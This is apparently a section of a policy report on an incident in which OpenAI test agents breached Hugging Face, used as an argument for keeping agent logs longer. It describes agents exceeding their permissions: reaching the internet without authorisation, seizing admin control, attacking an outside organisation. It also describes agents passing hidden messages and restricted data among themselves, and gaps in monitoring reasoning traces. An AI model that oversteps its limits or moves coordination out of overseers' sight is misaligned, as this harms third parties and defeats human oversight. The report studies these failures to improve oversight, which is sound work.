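OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The table follows OpenAI's own account.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report mentions no response |
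| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders linked to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of an internal system | Replaced the system, tightened access and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity, which they later linked to ExploitGym | Stopped the tests and connected them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

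Responders to the 27 June alert correctly identified the message board two weeks before the attack. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed or see the significance of the agents' communication. When testing resumed, agents set up a new board within about a day.

OpenAI does not publish the messages between the responders and these leaders. The leaders may have received a report that left out the board, a report that mentioned it without explaining why it mattered, or no report at all. The first two would be examples of the omission and vague wording that affect summaries of agent logs, but in this case people who already had the evidence would have written the report.

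Monitoring the agents' reasoning traces could have alerted OpenAI to the attack, since many agents wrote in them that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. But OpenAI had focused such monitoring more on coding agents used by its own staff than on research runs like these. Even a mediocre summary of the traces might have revealed that hundreds of agents were discussing the same attack.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and it doesn't give a false alarm rate. If a monitor also sent urgent alerts about thousands of harmless runs, its alerts might get the same response as the one in June.

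OpenAI needed Hugging Face's records to confirm that the two cases were connected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files, and had found the address of an OpenAI system during its own investigation.

### Later searches of old records

After the incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning and actions from millions of past training and evaluation runs. It found that agents had been leaving messages for one another since at least 12 May. During one of the training runs behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents were not allowed to have, rose sharply. Agents also became more likely to probe systems outside their task, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it.

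These searches are the strongest reason in this case to keep the full record. OpenAI did not recognise the pattern as it developed, and could find it later only because the company still had the models' reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight made its searches better at finding such behaviour.

The search was still incomplete by September. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communication earlier in the year, though this did not amount to hacking. The report drew on six independent investigations and data Reuters had reviewed, which shows that outsiders could find activity that OpenAI had not made public.

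In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI said its review was continuing and that it was prioritising cases by the type and severity of their effect on other organisations. It said it had not yet found anything else that matched the Hugging Face attack in severity or scale. Those priorities are sensible, but the statement can cover only the runs OpenAI had examined by then.

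In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally. In October, OpenAI disclosed another four incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two incidents as critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

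Delays like these make short retention periods risky. Under a 30-day limit, OpenAI would have deleted the records of the first messages from May before the attack on Hugging Face began. A 90-day limit would have preserved them until 10 August, six days before METR's last day on site.
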